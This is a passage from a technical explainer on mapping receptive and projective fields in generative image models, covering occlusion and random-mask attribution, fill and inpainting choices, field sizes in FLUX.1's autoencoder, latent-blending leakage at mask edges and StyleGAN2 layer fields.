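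A code of typical length can still fail to produce a usable picture. Bodin and colleagues gave two generators a code whose values were all equal, scaled to the most likely length, and both failed. Generation also failed from the mean of the latent distribution, which is its most probable point but lacks the variation of a real sample. A random draw is therefore a safer starting code than all zeros for mapping a diffusion model's projective fields.

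Spherical interpolation has other limits:

- It doesn't fully reproduce the distribution of typical codes. *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) found that it matched the average squared length but not the rest of the distribution.
- If the two codes have different lengths, the path can pass through lengths outside the range between them, as Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, point out.
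- It gives up simple vector arithmetic, in which adding the same direction to different codes makes the same kind of change. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) treats this as a reason to keep straight lines and fix the length problem another way.

Another problem is that codes recovered from real photographs often share a small bias. Landolsi and Kahl show that averaging N such codes and restoring the usual length multiplies the bias by about √N, so 64 codes make it about eight times as large. They also tested how much a bias matters at each stage of Stable Diffusion by shifting two latent channels in opposite directions in the top quarter of the code. Shifting the finished code changed only the matching part of the picture, and the effect was hardly noticeable until the shift was quite large. The picture was much more sensitive to shifts in the starting noise, which they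 attribute to the network that removes the noise rather than the final decoder.

All these corrections assume that typical codes follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. A latent space learned by an encoder may have empty regions between its populated ones, and a path can cross them even if its length stays normal. *LeDiFlow* (Zwick, Friederich and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by training a second flow model that maps Gaussian noise to learned codes. To interpolate between two codes, it maps both back to the Gaussian space, interpolates there and maps the result forward again. The intermediate pictures were valid faces and scenes, though of varying quality.

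### Finding unused factors

Training often leaves some latents unused, and sweeping one of them produces no visible change. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) reports an entire group of unused latents in a model of scientific images.

In a VAE, the encoder offers a second test. For an unused latent, it returns the prior distribution whatever the image. The training penalty for departing from the prior, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, can therefore serve as a score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, compared with the standard one, it equals

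½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An unused latent has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, so it scores 0. A latent that the encoder places at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 scores about 2.3. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) combines this score with sweeps to choose the number of latents in a model of how materials look. The researchers settled on six, which left none unused.

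In a GAN, only the decoder's response is available. For large codes, Rao and colleagues estimate the squared length of every Jacobian column without computing the columns. They draw a random number for each pixel and pass this pattern backwards through the decoder to get one number per latent. The average square of that number, over many random patterns, equals the squared length of that latent's column. They found that eight patterns were enough for image data. Finite differences would need one extra decoding per latent, or 16,384 for a code with four channels of 64 by 64 values.

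A short column shows only that a latent has little effect near the code tested. In the max(0, z − 1) example, the slope is zero for 84% of starting codes, so eight random ones would all miss the effect about a quarter of the time. Before calling a latent unused, it is better to also sweep it across its whole usual range from several starting codes. If the KL score is high but the picture barely changes, the latent may control a small detail.

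### Measuring the response in a power spectrum

The final comparison doesn't have to be pixel by pixel. In *Recovering Missing Degrees of Freedom in Simulation-Trained Field-Level Generative Models*, Shirasaki and Ikeda (2026) studied a flow model that generates maps of matter in the universe. Astronomers make such maps from weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. The model was trained on 10,000 simulated maps, but the maps it generated varied too little from one to the next.

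To restore the missing variation, Shirasaki and Ikeda added latents by hand. Some act uniformly across the map, while others follow a single wave from one side to the other. They then set one latent to 1, kept the others at 0, and calculated

ΔP/P = P(ℓ; θᵢ = 1) / P(ℓ; θᵢ = 0) − 1

P is the power spectrum, which measures how much the map varies at each spatial scale. Larger ℓ means finer detail. This is a finite step of size 1 from a starting value of 0. To rank the latents, the researchers squared the response at each scale, added the squares and took the square root.

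A power spectrum suits these maps because clumps of matter appear in different places in each one, and cosmologists care more about their statistics than their positions. But a power spectrum doesn't record location. Moving the bar around the ring of 100 pixels would not change its power spectrum, so a factor that controls position would seem to have no effect.

The uniform latents had far larger effects than the wave-shaped ones. Shirasaki and Ikeda conclude that the missing variation comes mainly from changes on the largest scales. But some of the gap between the two kinds of latent probably comes from the choice of measurement. Multiplying a whole map by e^0.1 raises its total power by 22%. If the exponent instead follows a wave between −0.1 and 0.1, the brighter and dimmer regions largely cancel, and the total rises by only about 1%, even though the pixels at the crest of the wave change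 as much as in the first case.

The strongest latent also changed the power by different amounts at different scales, so it does more than make the whole map stronger or weaker. Shirasaki and Ikeda then inferred its value from noisy maps that differed from the training data. The inferred value fell for simulations that included gas and black holes, which reduce the lensing power, and rose when the galaxies were farther away, which increases the power. Both shifts agree with the measured response.

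## How do you map the pixels that a factor is inferred from?

To map a receptive field, a researcher covers part of an image, encodes it again and checks whether the factor's inferred value has changed. The basic form of this method, called masking or occlusion, has five steps:

1. Encode the original image and note the factor's value, fₖ(x).
2. Cover a small patch, for example with a grey square.
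3. Encode the covered image and note how far the factor's value has moved.
4. Shift the patch by a few pixels and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
5. Give each pixel the average change over all the patches that covered it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining a network's output, credits the technique to Zeiler and Fergus, who used it on image classifiers. The technique works for any number that a network computes from an image, including a latent value. With a VAE, the inferred variance is also worth recording, because hiding a patch may make the estimate less certain without changing the mean.

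### Sliding a patch across the image

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used masking to measure the receptive fields of units in two image classifiers, one trained on scenes and one on objects. From a set of 200,000 images, they took the ones that activated each unit most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11 by 11 pixel patch covering a different position on a grid with 3-pixel spacing, and mapped how much the unit's activation changed at each position. They then centred each map on the location of the unit's strongest response and averaged the maps.

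In the later layers, the measured fields were much smaller than the architectural ones. An early layer of the scene classifier had an architectural field 19 pixels wide and a measured field 17.8 pixels wide. In the last pooling layer, the architectural field was 195 pixels wide and the measured field was 72. The classifier trained on objects had nearly the same widths.

The shifting step works because a convolutional network applies the same unit at many positions. A VAE's latent factor usually has one value for the whole image, so there is no position to centre on. Averaging over many photographs can then blur the map, as it blurred the projective field of the moving bar.

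Covering parts of a full image can reveal the distant pixels that isolated dots missed in Zhu and Rozell's sparse coding model. In *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) found a related problem with bars, a standard stimulus in neuroscience. In three image classifiers, maps made with bars became unreliable beyond the early-to-middle layers because bars activated the units less strongly than natural images did.

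A square patch also adds four sharp edges to the image, and the encoder may respond to those. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, avoid this with a soft patch. They trained an image encoder to produce the same feature map as a second network that reads the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. To see which parts of a picture the encoder used, they replaced each pixel u with

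x′(u) = (1 − G(u)) x(u) + G(u) x̄

where x̄ is the average brightness around the patch and G(u) = exp(−d²/2σ²), with d the distance from the patch's centre and σ = 4 pixels. The patch replaces the central pixel completely, and a pixel 4 pixels away by about 61%. It moves 2 pixels at a time. For each position j, the researchers calculated the change Δⱼ as 1 minus the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the original and covered images. The map is a weighted average of these changes:

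R(u) = Σⱼ Δⱼ Gⱼ(u) / Σⱼ Gⱼ(u)

For a single latent factor, Δⱼ would be the absolute change in fₖ.

Wang and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and found about six regions above 0.6 per image, with an average size of 148 pixels. They concluded that the encoder relies on a few separate places rather than evenly on the whole image. The rescaling weakens that conclusion because every map reaches 1 by construction, so an encoder that depended almost equally on all pixels would also have regions above 0.6. The patch also accounts for much of the regions' size. If the output depended on one pixel and changed in proportion to how fully the patch covered it, the region above 0.6 would still measure about 100 pixels.

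### Patch size and redundant evidence

Smaller patches give sharper maps. With the five-step procedure, a patch 11 pixels wide blurs one important pixel into a spot 21 pixels wide that fades towards its edges.

But small patches can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. Suppose an encoder computes a factor as f = max(left, right), where left and right measure how visible each eye is, and both equal 1. Covering either eye alone leaves f at 1, so a small patch gives a blank map even though the encoder uses only the eyes. A patch large enough to cover both eyes changes f, but it also covers the bridge of the nose, so the map gives the bridge the same importance as the eyes.

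In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen mapped the same images with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide, and the maps differed. I would not trust a map feature that appears at only one patch size.

Random masks deal with redundancy by hiding many places at once. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, fill a 7 by 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset. Multiplying the image by this mask fades some regions to zero. The score of pixel i is

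Rᵢ = average over masks of s(h, h̄) Mᵢ

where h and h̄ are the encoder's outputs for the original and masked images, s is their cosine similarity, and Mᵢ is 1 if the mask leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides it. A pixel scores highly if the output stays close to the original whenever that pixel is visible.

This formula covers the encoder's whole output. For one factor, you can instead compare its average value when a pixel is visible with its average value when the pixel is hidden. If random masks hide each eye half the time, f is always 1 when the left eye is visible and averages 0.5 when it is hidden. The difference is 0.5, and it is the same for the right eye, so both eyes appear on the map.

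The method requires 3,000 encodings per image, one for each mask. Wickstrøm and colleagues state that this keeps the error in each score below 0.01 with 99% probability. However, their formula, N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) for an error t and a failure probability δ, guarantees an error of only about 0.03 with 3,000 masks and would require about 26,500 for 0.01. Their measured errors were well below the guaranteed limit, so the maps are probably more accurate than the formula implies. *REPEAT* (2024) derives a new bound that reduces the number of masks needed.

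One can also search for the most informative mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix how much of the image stays visible, blur the rest, and adjust the mask to maximize a chosen unit's activation. They repeat this for six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image, and report the smallest that preserves the original activation. They restrict the search to smooth masks because unrestricted ones tend to exploit quirks of the network, much as adversarial images do.

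The search should find the smallest visible area that keeps the latent factor's value close to the original, rather than the area that gives the highest value. In the three-pixel model, the image (1, 1, 1) gives factor 1 a value of 0.5, and blacking out pixel 3 raises it to 0.625. A search for the highest value would leave pixel 3 out of the map because its influence is negative. The map still depends on whether the search preserves the value or deletes the evidence for it. In the eye example, keeping one eye visible is enough to preserve f, but removing the evidence requires covering both.

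### What to put in place of the covered pixels

An encoder needs a number for every pixel, so covering a patch means replacing its pixels with other values. The choice of fill value can change the map more than the choice of patch.

In the three-pixel model, the image (1, 1, 0) gives factor 1 an inferred value of 0.625. The table compares two ways of hiding each pixel. The first sets it to zero. The second treats it as missing and works out the best estimate from the other two pixels.

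| Hidden pixel | Encoder's weight | Change if set to zero | Change if treated as missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.225 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.025 |

Setting pixel 2 to zero has twice the effect of removing it, because a black pixel 2 counts as evidence against factor 1, while a missing one provides no evidence. The inferred variance is 0.375 when all three pixels are known. It rises to 0.5 when pixel 2 is missing but doesn't change when pixel 2 is set to zero.

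The estimate for factor 1 depends on pixel 3, but the map doesn't show this because pixel 3 is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The pixel's darkness suggests that factor 2 is low, which leaves factor 1 to account for the brightness of pixel 2. Without pixel 3, the estimate for factor 2 rises from 0.125 to 0.2, and the estimate for factor 1 falls to 0.6.

You can get the "missing" result from the ordinary encoder by filling the hidden pixel with its expected value based on the visible pixels. Given pixels 1 and 3, the model's expected value for pixel 2 is 0.5, and filling it with 0.5 gives factor 1 a value of 0.5, the same as when pixel 2 is missing. If the encoder is nonlinear, you instead have to encode many plausible fills and average the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes this approach to Zintgraf and colleagues, and notes that it requires a model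 of how the hidden pixels depend on the visible ones.

Treating pixels as missing brings back the problem of redundancy, since neighbouring pixels can stand in for each other. The drop is 0.225 when only pixel 1 is missing and 0.125 when only pixel 2 is missing, but the full 0.625 when both are. In the table, the column for pixels set to zero measures how the encoder reacts to black there, while the column for missing pixels measures what each pixel adds to the rest of the image.

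Simple fills can fail to show which pixels some factors depend on. The soft patch used by Wang and colleagues keeps the local average brightness, so the map would be almost blank for a factor that tracks a photograph's overall brightness. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves colour and rough shape.

To measure how much information different fills leave behind, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and used a classifier to identify the bird. It was right for 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the images with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey one, 8.9% with a generated background and 4.4% with random noise. The bird's outline remained visible in the blurred, grey and noisy versions, so the low figure for noise doesn't prove that noise removes the most information. The noise may simply disrupt the classifier.

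### Masked images are unfamiliar to the encoder

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square may change an encoder's output simply because the photographs it was trained on had no such squares. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Greying out much of the background reduced this to 0.003, although the car was still there. When they greyed out random segments of 200 photographs, the classifier assigned about a fifth of the resulting images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods.

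A VAE's uncertainty may not reveal that this is happening. In *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, a standard VAE trained on handwritten digits had no higher uncertainty for scrambled pixels or images from other datasets than for real digits. Uncertainty did increase for these inputs in the version with an extra latent for contrast.

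Wickstrøm and colleagues are less worried about unfamiliar images. When they replaced their zero fill with noise matched to the dataset's average and spread, the scores for their maps changed by at most 3 percentage points. But these scores measure how well a map overlaps with objects that people labelled, so a map could shift from a dog's ears to its paws without its score dropping.

### Filling the hole with a generated patch

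An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole in an image with content that fits the surroundings. The result looks more like a normal photograph, and the fill approximates the "missing" column of the table. Medical researchers also use inpainting to replace lesions in scans with healthy-looking tissue, according to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025).

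Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter called DeepFill to three masking methods. When a grey patch 53 pixels wide lay entirely outside the object, the classifier's output still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a patch generated by DeepFill. With DeepFill, the maps also varied less when the patch size changed, by two of three similarity measures. DeepFill was good at replacing a bird with background, but when it filled in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks.

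Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, give an example where simple fills fail. They tried eight plain colours, including black and various averages of the surroundings, on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none of the resulting maps ranked the plaster as the most important region. A newer inpainter, LaMa, did. They also measured how far the masked images were from real ones in terms of the classifier's internal features, where a lower score means more realistic:

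| Fill | Distance from real images |
| --- | --- |
| Average colour of each segment | 30.5 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 |
| LaMa | 6.7 |

By this measure, the older inpainter was worse than a flat colour, so generated content is not automatically more realistic.

A better inpainter can also redraw the object that was masked. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, LaMa redrew them from a thin rim of red left outside the mask. Widening the mask by 8 pixels hid the rim, and the classifier's confidence dropped. The wider mask also removes pixels from neighbouring regions, which reduces the map's resolution.

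The same failure is easy to produce in the three-pixel model. An inpainter that copied pixel 1 into pixel 2 would restore the image exactly, so factor 1 would stay at 0.625 and pixel 2 would seem irrelevant. Filling pixel 2 with zero instead would change factor 1 by −0.25. Because the map depends on both the encoder and the inpainter, a careful study should repeat it with a second inpainter, or at least with several fills from the same one.

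### Gradients

One backward pass through the network computes row k of the encoder's Jacobian, which measures how sensitive factor k is to each pixel. This requires no patch or fill value. A patch 29 pixels wide that slides 3 pixels at a time needs 4,356 encodings for a 224 by 224 image. In the three-pixel model, the gradient is (0.375, 0.25, −0.125), so it shows that the factor depends on pixel 3 even when that pixel is black.

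But the gradient only describes very small changes. In the example with f = max(left, right), if the left eye is slightly more visible than the right, the gradient is 1 for the left eye and 0 for the right, even though covering the left eye would barely change f.

Some popular refinements make the maps worse. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients to produce a cleaner map, which can remove pixels that lower a factor through explaining away. Fong and colleagues cite earlier findings that some gradient-based methods produce the same map regardless of which output is being explained, or even regardless of the network's weights. A simple check is to compare the maps of two different factors, and then the maps from trained and untrained encoders.

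Wickstrøm and colleagues compared random masks with gradients on an encoder trained without labels. The pixel ranked most important fell on a labelled object in 68.7% of images with random masks and 59.9% with gradients. But their gradient map averages the signed gradients of all the encoder's outputs, so opposite effects cancel. A map of one factor doesn't need this averaging, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method would map a factor better.

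### Averaging images by the factor's response

The third approach does not alter any image. It encodes a large collection, multiplies each image by the factor's inferred value and averages the results:

RFₖ = average over x of μₖ(x) · x

where μₖ(x) is the inferred mean of factor k. Pixels that tend to be bright when the factor is high come out positive. Neuroscientists call this a spike-triggered average.

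The explaining-away VAE study used this formula for all 1,800 latents of its models of natural images. Many of the maps were small striped patches, and a smaller group had no clear structure. In a second test, which doesn't depend on how the maps look, the researchers replaced each latent with its average value and measured how much the reconstructed images changed. The latents with striped maps contributed most to the reconstructions, and the others contributed very little.

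The study averaged over natural image patches, whereas Csikor and colleagues used white noise. As in the three-pixel model, averaging over realistic images can give the projective field instead of the inference weights, so the study's maps may reflect how a latent changes the generated image more than which pixels the encoder uses to infer it. For a linear encoder, multiplying the average by the inverse of the images' covariance matrix recovers the encoder's weights.

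Even with that correction, the method gives one map per factor for the whole collection, so unlike masking, it can't show which pixels mattered in a particular photograph.

### Testing a map by deletion

If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones first should change the output quickly. The deletion test removes pixels in that order in small steps, encodes the image after each step and plots the output against the share of pixels removed. For a classifier, the plotted output is the probability of the correct class, and the score is the area under the curve, where lower is better.

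Agarwal and Nguyen scored their maps this way and included random maps for comparison:

| Map | Objects (ImageNet) | Scenes (Places365) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Sliding grey patch | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Sliding patch with inpainting | 0.177 | 0.194 |

On scenes, the grey patch did worse than random. Without the random row, nobody would have noticed, so every deletion test should include one.

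The test needs adapting for latent factors because their values can rise or fall. For the image (1, 1, 1) in the three-pixel model, factor 1 starts at 0.5. Blacking out the pixels in order of the size of their weights takes it to 0.125, then −0.125, then back up to 0. The area under a curve of these values means little. Plotting the absolute distance from the starting value is better, although that distance also rises and then falls here, from 0.375 to 0.625 to 0.5.

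The deletion test also needs a fill value. Agarwal and Nguyen removed pixels by setting them to zero, so part of each drop in probability may come from the image becoming unfamiliar to the classifier. A test with black fill also tends to favour maps made with black fill. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces the removed pixels using Stable Diffusion, guided towards the classifier's second most probable class, and checks whether the classifier switches to that class. Stable Diffusion inpaints isolated pixels poorly, so the test removes blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. It removes at most 50% of the image, because Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object when it has more space to fill.

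### Models without an encoder

For a GAN, a researcher can find an image's latents by searching for the values whose generated picture best matches the image. To map a receptive field, they hide a patch of the image and search again.

The search's one real advantage over an encoder is that it needs no fill value, because the researcher can leave the hidden pixels out of the comparison between the generated and target images. In the three-pixel model, minimising the sum of the squared error over the visible pixels and the squared length of the latent code gives exactly the "missing" column of the table.

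But the map then depends on how the researcher sets up the search. Suppose they leave out the penalty on the code's length. The search fits the image (1, 1, 0) perfectly with factor 1 at 1 and factor 2 at 0. Any two of the three pixels are enough to determine both values, so hiding a single pixel changes neither value and the map is blank. If the researcher hides pixels 1 and 2 together, no visible pixel constrains factor 1, and a gradient search leaves it at its starting value.

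With a deep generator, the search for a latent code can stop at different solutions for the same image. Running the search several times on the intact image, from different starting codes, before masking anything helps measure this variation. If a factor's value varies by 0.3 between these runs, a change of 0.2 after masking is not evidence that the factor depends on the hidden patch. Training an encoder for the GAN removes this variation, but the map then shows which pixels that encoder uses.

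### Hiding words instead of pixels

Researchers use similar tests on language models, where the input regions are tokens (words or parts of words). *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested features, which are internal variables that researchers label according to the text that activates them. It presented a word alone or with only a few neighbouring words and checked whether the feature still activated. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on "coffee" in any context. Another feature with coffee in its label did not activate on the word alone, so it depended on surrounding words that the label didn't mention.

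Removing the context has the same weakness as a grey patch, because a single word is an unusual input for a model trained on long passages. The opposite test inserts tokens into unrelated text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applied it to features that seemed to track reasoning. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal activity using many variables, only a few of which are active at once. The study also found that between 30% and 78% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, received more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens.

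## How far do these fields spread in today's image generators?

In the image generator FLUX.1, changing the latents at one position mainly affects pixels within about 16 pixels of it, but also slightly changes pixels across much of a 256 by 256 image. Whether that counts as a local field depends on how you measure it. In *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, Bradbury and Zhong mapped the spread in both directions through FLUX.1's autoencoder, because a common image-editing method assumes that the spread is local.

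### Why each latent position seems to own a patch

FLUX.1's encoder halves an image's width and height three times, so a 256 by 256 image becomes a 32 by 32 grid of positions, each with 16 latent values. One step across the grid corresponds to 8 pixels, so it seems natural to match each position with its own 8 by 8 patch. Each of the 16 channels also looks like a small version of the original image when displayed as a picture.

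Neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, but the convolutions let each one depend on a square 217 pixels wide, so the squares of two neighbours overlap by 209 pixels.

### Counting the layers

A 3 by 3 convolution combines each value with its immediate neighbours, which widens the field by two steps on the current grid. Each halving doubles the number of pixels in a step, so later convolutions add more:

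| Encoder stage | Convolutions | Pixels added by each | Total width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Full resolution | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Half resolution | 5 | 4 | 33 |
| Quarter resolution | 5 | 8 | 73 |
| Eighth resolution | 4 | 16 | 137 |
| Middle block | 4 | 16 | 201 |
| Last layer | 1 | 16 | 217 |

Le and Borji point out that the same operations in reverse order give the fields of a decoder. In FLUX.1's decoder, 11 convolutions at the coarsest resolution widen one latent position to 23. The decoder then enlarges the grid three times. Each enlargement doubles the width, the next convolution adds 2, and six more add 12. The width is therefore 60 after the first round, 134 after the second and 282 after the third. The last layer brings it to 284 pixels.

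Bradbury and Zhong report 536 pixels instead, apparently because their formula counts the enlargements twice. It adds 16 pixels for each of the last seven convolutions, although a 3 by 3 convolution at full resolution adds only 2. They also calculate that 35.5 latent positions can affect one output pixel. At 8 pixels per position, that is 284 pixels, which agrees with the direct count.

None of these figures is a true limit, because strictly both architectural fields cover the whole image. The encoder and decoder each have an attention layer in the middle, which Bradbury and Zhong left out of the calculation, and it lets every position draw on every other. FLUX.1 also uses GroupNorm, a normalisation layer that rescales values using their mean and variance over the whole grid, so a change in one corner slightly alters the scaling everywhere. The newer FLUX.2 autoencoder also combines convolutions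 with GroupNorm and attention.

Even a very weak global influence can have visible effects. Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, studied networks that label cells and tissue in microscope images too large to process whole. They compared a network's predictions for the same place in two overlapping tiles, away from the tile edges. When a convolutional network used fixed normalisation statistics, the predictions matched exactly. When it calculated the statistics separately for each tile, the typical mismatch was between 5% and 16%, depending on the dataset. Yet the effective field they mapped with gradients was the same in both cases.

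Image generators have the same problem when they decode a very large picture in patches. In *UltraFlash*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) traced the seams between patches to inconsistent GroupNorm statistics. Reusing statistics from a few reference patches let them decode with much less overlap between patches.

### Nudging one position or one pixel

Bradbury and Zhong measured the effective fields on 256 by 256 images, pooling 128 × 3 probes. For the decoder, they added 0.001 to all 16 values at one latent position, decoded the result and measured the change at each pixel. For the encoder, they changed one pixel by 0.05 and measured the change at each latent position.

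They then calculated the radius of the circle around the nudged point that contains 50% or 90% of the effect's energy, the sum of the squared changes. They give each radius as a fraction of the image's diagonal, which is 362 pixels here. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the radii for an effect that starts at the centre and spreads evenly over the whole image.

| Test | Radius for 50% | Radius for 90% |
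| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder | 16 pixels | 105 pixels |
| Encoder | 33 pixels | 129 pixels |
| Evenly spread effect | 102 pixels | 143 pixels |

Both fields look local at 50% of the energy, but at 90% the encoder's radius is close to that of an effect with no preferred location. The decoder's field has a sharp core and a long, weak tail. For a position near the centre, the ring between 16 and 105 pixels has about 43 times the area of the core but less energy, so the average squared change per pixel is about 50 times smaller there.

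This tail is much heavier than the bell curve Luo and colleagues derived for simple stacks of convolutions. For a two-dimensional bell curve, the 90% radius is about 1.8 times the 50% radius. In FLUX.1, the ratio is 6.6 for the decoder and 3.9 for the encoder. Attention and GroupNorm are likely causes, since the derivation covers neither, but the probes do not separate their effects from those of the convolutions. Luo and colleagues also measured a trained segmentation network and found that its effective field was only about 150 pixels wide, while its architectural field was 505.

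The tail also depends on the picture. In the decoder maps, it seemed to follow high-contrast structures in the source image. A third test traced a 5 by 5 pixel patch back to the latents it depended on, and showed several separate clusters as well as the central peak.

The measurements have some limits:

- The decoder test changes 16 latents at once, so it gives the field of a position rather than of a single latent factor. One channel could be much more local than another.
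- The encoder test shows which latents respond to one pixel, which is the reverse of a receptive field. The two have the same shape in a purely convolutional network away from the image's edges, but attention can make them differ.
- The radii vary widely between probes. The encoder's 50% radius is 33 pixels, give or take 30.
- A 256 by 256 image limits how far an effect can spread, so the radii may not carry over to the larger images that people usually generate.

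### How the threshold decides whether a field is local

Suppose that changing a latent alters a 16 by 16 pixel block by 1 and every other pixel in a 256 by 256 image by 0.04. Common measures describe this field very differently:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Pixels that change by at least 4.5% of the peak | A square 16 pixels wide |
| Pixels that change by at least 1% of the peak | The whole image |
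| Radius containing 50% of the squared change | 8 pixels |
| Radius containing 90% of the squared change | 117 pixels |
| Share of the squared change outside the block | 29% |
| Share of the absolute change outside the block | 91% |

Luo and colleagues used the 4.5% cutoff, which removes the tail completely. Squaring also reduces the tail's weight, because a change of 0.04 becomes 0.0016. A map of absolute changes would give the tail far more weight.

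The right measure and cutoff depend on the use. The core is probably enough to find out which object a latent controls. The tail matters when the goal is to change one part of a photograph and leave the rest alone, because people notice a slight colour shift over a large area.

### Why blending latents leaks across a mask

Many inpainting tools work directly on the latents. They shrink the mask by a factor of 8 to match the latent grid, then combine the latents of the original image, z_A, with the new ones, z_B:

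z = (1 − m) z_A + m z_B

Here m is the shrunken mask, which is 0 where the original should stay and 1 where the new content should go. *Order within Chaos* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images, notes that this kind of replacement is widespread but not strictly equivalent to combining the pixels.

The first problem is that the encoder's field crosses the edge of the mask. Latents just outside the edge carry information about pixels inside it, and the tool keeps those latents. *JUST-DUB-IT* (2026), a paper on dubbing videos, demonstrates this by covering a speaker's lips with green, encoding the video, and regenerating the latents over the lips. Green still appeared around the mouth and lower face, but a wider latent mask removed it. In *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026), the outline of a blue shirt similarly leaked into an edited video. Enlarging the mask reduced the leak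 but slightly altered the surroundings. A wider margin can cover the core of the field, but covering 90% of the effect in FLUX.1 would take a margin of more than 100 pixels.

Masking latents can also shift colours far from the mask's edge. *PI-Light* (2026) encoded an image, masked part of the latents and decoded the rest. Col1ours shifted and blurring appeared across the whole area that had been kept. GroupNorm could be one cause. If a feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the grid, and masking sets a typical tenth of its values to 0, the variance falls to 0.9. Normalisation divides by the square root of the variance, so all the other values grow by about 5%.

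Encoding and decoding an image alters it slightly even if nobody edits the latents, so some of the change outside a mask isn't leakage. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) attributes 97.3% of the shift in the background's frequency spectrum after inpainting to encoding and decoding, and 1.6% to the diffusion network. A fair test of leakage should therefore compare the edited image with an unedited reconstruction, not the original photograph.

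Soft masks cause a further problem, because the correct result may not be a mixture of the two latents. Suppose a latent value is 1.0 for the original image and 1.2 for the new one, but encoding the correctly combined pixels gives 1.5. The weight m on the new latent would have to be 2.5. Bradbury and Zhong found that more than half of FLUX.1's latent entries needed weights outside the range from 0 to 1. That count may exaggerate the damage, since the weight becomes extreme whenever the two values are nearly equal, even if the error is small.

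The same nonlinearity affects resizing. Lai and colleagues point out that enlarging a latent grid doesn't give the same result as decoding it, enlarging the picture and encoding it again. They replace these three steps with a small network that processes the latents in 64 by 64 patches, with 8 extra positions of context on every side.

### A learned correction

Bradbury and Zhong's solution is DecFormer, a small network with 7.7 million parameters. It predicts a separate weight α between 0 and 1 for each latent entry and adds a correction s:

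z = (1 − α) z_A + α z_B + s

They trained it to match the latents that the encoder produces from correctly combined pixels, and also compared the decoded images. A version with unconstrained weights and no correction term had 30% more error near mask edges.

On 50 test images at 1024 by 1024, DecFormer cut the average error near the mask edge from 0.141 to 0.060 for hard-edged masks, and from 0.050 to 0.018 for soft ones. Across the four kinds of mask tested, the reduction ranged from 54% to 64%. Without DecFormer, the error peaked at the edge and fell off slowly on both sides, as expected from a field with a core and a tail.

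The gain was smaller when FLUX.1 also had to generate the missing content. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 23.5 to 20.6. A little extra training of FLUX.1 lowered the distance to 19.3, about the same as FLUX.1 Fill, a version fully trained for inpainting. FLUX.1 Fill still reproduced the original pixels more accurately. DecFormer fixes how the two sets of latents join but does not improve the content generated for the gap.

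*Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) instead changes the decoder. It gives the decoder the original pixels outside the mask and trains it on deliberately distorted colours so that it learns to match the areas inside and outside the mask. Supplying the original pixels without this training reduced the colour mismatch but did not remove it.

### StyleGAN2, layer by layer

The table gives the full set of generative fields that He and colleagues calculated for the 256 by 256 model, as widths in pixels:

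| Resolution | First layer | Second layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 506 | – |
| 8 × 8 | 379 | 251 |
| 16 × 16 | 187 | 123 |
| 32 × 32 | 91 | 59 |
| 64 × 64 | 43 | 27 |
| 128 × 128 | 19 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 7 | 3 |

These fields are for a single position in a layer, not for a style value. A style value rescales a whole channel at every position, so even in the last layer it can change the entire picture. The figure of 3 pixels measures how fine the changes are, not how far they extend. Late layers can therefore alter the colour tone of a whole face without moving its features.

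He and colleagues predicted that a layer can control only features smaller than its generative field. Faces in their data were about 142 pixels wide, so layers with smaller fields should not be able to turn a head. To test this, they copied the pose and expression of one face onto another, using only some of the layers each time. Lower errors are better:

| Fields of the layers used | Expression error | Pose error |
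| --- | --- | --- |
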